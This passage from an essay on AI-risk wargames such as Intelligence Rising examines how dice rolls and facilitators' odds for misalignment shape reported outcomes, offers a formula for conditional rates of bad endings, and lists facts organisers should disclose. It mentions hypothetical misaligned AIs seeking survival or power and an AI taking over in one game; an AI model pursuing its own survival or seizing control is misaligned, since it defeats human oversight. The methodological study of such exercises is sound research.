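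The treaty finding, for example, is mostly about the players' choices. Once the major teams have signed, the facilitator asks each one privately whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the teams put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. Only a few games have had such a treaty, but in those, at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity usually cheated. The facilitators' opinion affects whether the cheating works, but the players decide whether to try.

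The finding about stopping before AGI can come about in two ways. If the game ends while development is still on hold, nobody rolls for safety and no AI can destroy the world. If the teams use the time to check their systems and then deploy, the facilitator may give them better odds, believing that checking helps. That belief is reasonable, but games run by someone who holds it can't be evidence for it.

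The facilitators saw players on the Chinese team put research into safety and behave more predictably than the American team, and concluded that games in which China wins often have less existential risk. But the players, most of them from Europe and North America, were imagining how China would act, and the lower risk depends on how much safety research improves the roll under the rule.

### The other dice

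Besides the safety roll, the ending is also shaped by a die roll that helps choose the American government every two turns, or four years of game time. Its odds depend on factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), who is in power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke up earlier agreements and tended to end badly. They add that much depends on how players portray the new president, and that even American players struggle to switch from playing one party to the other.

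The session that ended with worldwide Chinese rule shows how many rolls can come before the one for safety. Alphabet openly began building AGI in breach of a treaty. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, leaving the company with one unit of research talent, and Alphabet's roll to build the AGI failed. The American team had offered to submit to China in return for cooperation, but the facilitator gave the offer a low chance of success and the roll failed. The safety roll for China's AI services came last, and it decided only whether the AI could be trusted, because the players and earlier rolls had already decided whose AI it would be.

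The facilitator wrote afterwards that a roll should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its project secret, but the move had caught him off guard. If the project had stayed secret, China might not have attacked, and Alphabet might have been the one rolling for safety. A player who had tried both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures wargame of more than six hours made a more general complaint in a discussion under *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*. In both games, the player wanted creative strategies to get an accurate response, but felt the game master had time only for "quick ad-hoc calls".

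Comparing different games can help show which patterns come from a particular game's rulings. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* compares its simulation, in which language models run the companies, with the recurring patterns from Intelligence Rising, such as races between firms and blocs along national lines. The simulation has no true alignment to rule on, so any pattern that appears in both can't come from a safety roll. It could still come from an assumption the two share. For instance, both have supply-chain disruptions, but in the simulation these are shocks that the developers added.

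### Correcting for the odds

An organiser can keep the designer's odds from passing as a finding by reporting conditional results, meaning results for one alignment state at a time. Suppose an organiser runs 20 games, 12 with a misaligned AI and 8 with an aligned one. Nine of the 12 misaligned games end badly, and so does one of the 8 aligned games. The obvious summary is that half of all games ended badly. A reader can replace the organiser's mix with *p*, their own probability that the AI is misaligned:

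rate of bad endings = *p* × (rate if misaligned) + (1 − *p*) × (rate if aligned)

The rate is 75% when the AI is misaligned and 12.5% when it isn't, so assuming a 10% chance of misalignment gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 12.5%, or about 19%.

| Reader's chance of misalignment | Rate of bad endings | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9–50% |
| 60% | 50% | 33–67% |
| 90% | 69% | 43–84% |

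The organiser's summary matches the middle row because 12 of the 20 AIs were misaligned. When quoted without the rest, "half of all games" hides its dependence on that mix, which reflects the organiser's opinion that the chance of misalignment is 60%, or the luck of the dice.

The ranges are wide because each rate is based on so few games. Nine bad endings out of 12 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 47% and 91%, and one out of 8 from a rate between 2% and 47%. For a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the eight aligned games. An organiser with 20 games would give that reader the most precise estimate by making the AI aligned in 17 or 18 of them. For a reader at 90%, the AI should be misaligned in about 18. An organiser who doesn't know the readers' views can do reasonably well with an even split.

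The odds also affect how much good play seems to matter. If better players cut bad endings in misaligned games from 75% to 50%, the overall rate falls from 69% to 46% at *p* = 0.9, but only from 19% to 16% at *p* = 0.1. Avoiding the bad ending in aligned games, for example by not switching off an AI that was helping, matters more when *p* is low. It cuts the overall rate from 19% to 8% at *p* = 0.1, but only from 69% to 68% at *p* = 0.9. People who disagree about how likely misalignment is may therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same 20 games about which skill governments should practise, and each conclusion can be right given the odds behind it.

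Readers can't make this correction without separate rates of bad endings for misaligned and aligned AIs. Suppose the organiser reports only that 12 of the 20 AIs were misaligned and 10 of the 20 games ended badly. Anywhere from 2 to 10 of the bad endings could have come from games with a misaligned AI. A reader who puts the chance of misalignment at 90% could then only narrow the rate of bad endings to between 25% and 75%, before allowing for chance variation between games.

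"Misaligned" can also cover AIs with different goals. In half of the 12 misaligned games, the AI might have wanted to survive, and in the other half it might have wanted power. If three of the survival games and all six of the power games ended badly, the combined rate would still be nine out of 12, or 75%. A reader who puts misalignment at 60% and expects any misaligned AI to want power should use 100% instead of 75%, which gives a 65% rate of bad endings. One who expects only the survival kind should use 50%, which gives 35%. The formula extends to a longer goal table by multiplying each goal's probability by its rate of bad endings and adding the results, but 20 games will leave some goals with one game or none.

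Somebody also has to decide which endings are bad. In the session that ended with Chinese rule, the AI was safe, but the United States was close to collapse. The American players would probably call that a bad ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who are committed to Western values, write that they have grown more accepting of China winning a race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. Suppose two of the seven good endings in the aligned games were of this kind. If the organiser counts them as bad, the rate of bad endings in aligned games rises from 12.5% to 37.5%. For a reader who thinks misalignment is 10% likely, the overall chance of a bad ending then rises from 19% to 41%. For a reader who thinks it is 90% likely, the chance rises only from 69% to 71%.

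### Where the correction fails

The formula works when something unrelated to the players, such as a roll before the first turn, decides the AI's true alignment. If the odds depend on how much the players invest in safety, the aligned and misaligned games will also have different kinds of players.

Suppose ten careful groups each have an 80% chance of an aligned AI and ten careless groups each have a 20% chance. Suppose alignment has no effect on the ending, but careful groups are better at avoiding wars, so their games end badly 20% of the time and those of careless groups 80% of the time. On average, eight of the ten aligned games belong to careful groups and eight of the ten misaligned ones to careless groups. Bad endings then make up 32% of aligned games and 68% of misaligned ones. The organiser would conclude that alignment matters a lot, although the difference comes entirely from how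 careful the groups were. Comparing groups that spent the same amount would avoid this mistake but would require many more games.

Intelligence Rising has a different problem, because its rules make the ending bad if the AI is unsafe. Close to 100% of games with a misaligned AI therefore end badly whatever the players do, so playing more games can't show how well people can contain one. The game can still show how often things go wrong when the AI is safe, for instance through war.

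Players' conduct also depends on the odds they expect, so the two rates may change with *p*. Players who expect a 90% chance of treachery will probably catch more misaligned AIs and reject more aligned ones. If that lowers the first rate from 75% to 60% and raises the second from 12.5% to 25%, 57% of games would end badly at *p* = 0.9, compared with 69% if the rates stayed the same.

The lower figure may not be the better forecast, because real officials don't know the true odds either and act on whatever they believe. For a forecast, *p* should be the reader's best estimate of how likely misalignment is, while the players' expectations should match those of real decision-makers, which may be very different. A reader who thinks misalignment is very likely and that governments don't take it seriously should want a game in which most AIs are misaligned and most players are relaxed about it.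 An organiser can create that difference only by saying little about the odds or by inviting people who aren't worried, and the first option is no longer possible once players have heard about earlier sessions.

Groups of players differ in other ways that a short series of games can't average out. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had 20 to 60 players each and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know a lot about AI risk. The other games had 4 to 20 players, and the groups included AI companies, insurers and university classes. Experience also matters. In the session that China won, the person playing China wrote that having played before gave him an unfair advantage.

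More games would help, but they take a lot of time. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work". Even the abbreviated version takes about three hours. Twenty games at the usual four to five hours would take up to 100 hours of play and, with ten players each, 200 players.

### What a game report should disclose

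Readers could make most of these corrections themselves if organisers published a page of facts with each series. The page should include:

- What settled the AI's true alignment, and on which turn. If a facilitator chose the odds, it should list which numbers on the die counted as safe each time.
- The goal table, if there was one, with its odds and where they came from.
- How many games had each kind of AI and how each of those games ended. Games that stopped before anyone settled the AI's alignment need a separate count.
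- What counts as a bad ending, and who made that judgement.
- What players knew or assumed about the odds, ideally from a guess each of them wrote down before play.
- How the organiser chose the players, which of them had played before, and who played the AI. The AI player's view of how hard alignment is belongs here too.
- Other rolls and on-the-spot rulings that changed the course of the game, such as an election or a failed treaty.
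- The total number of games, including any without written records, and changes to the rules along the way.

Some organisers already publish parts of this. RAND states that its report on the robot attack summarises four runs, and every group in it faced rogue agents, so the findings already apply only to that case. Sentient Futures gives the number of rounds, the length of the game and its reasons for choosing the players. It also describes how it changed the exercise between runs and says that amateurs forecast the starting scenario. Intelligence Rising's study discloses who ran the games and for whom, but none of its tables shows each game's safety odds alongside its ending, the information that would help readers most.

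The record can be short. Facilitators filled out the Intelligence Rising form for only 17 of 43 games, so they are unlikely to fill out a longer one. But someone could write down the kind of AI, the odds and the ending in a minute, while the players are still in the room. A line might read: "Game 14. Die rolled before turn 1. Aligned AI, 10% chance. Players' median guess beforehand: 80% misaligned. Ending: US shut the AI down on turn 5, China's AI took over on turn 7."

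Organisers have two understandable reasons for keeping such details private. One is that players who have read the goal table will know how suspicious to be, but an organiser can publish the table after a series ends and write a new one for the next. The other is that some sessions promise confidentiality. The participant who described "Optimal China" was bound by the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there, and so left out their own role and the other participants' names. They could still report how the game picked the AI's goals and who won.
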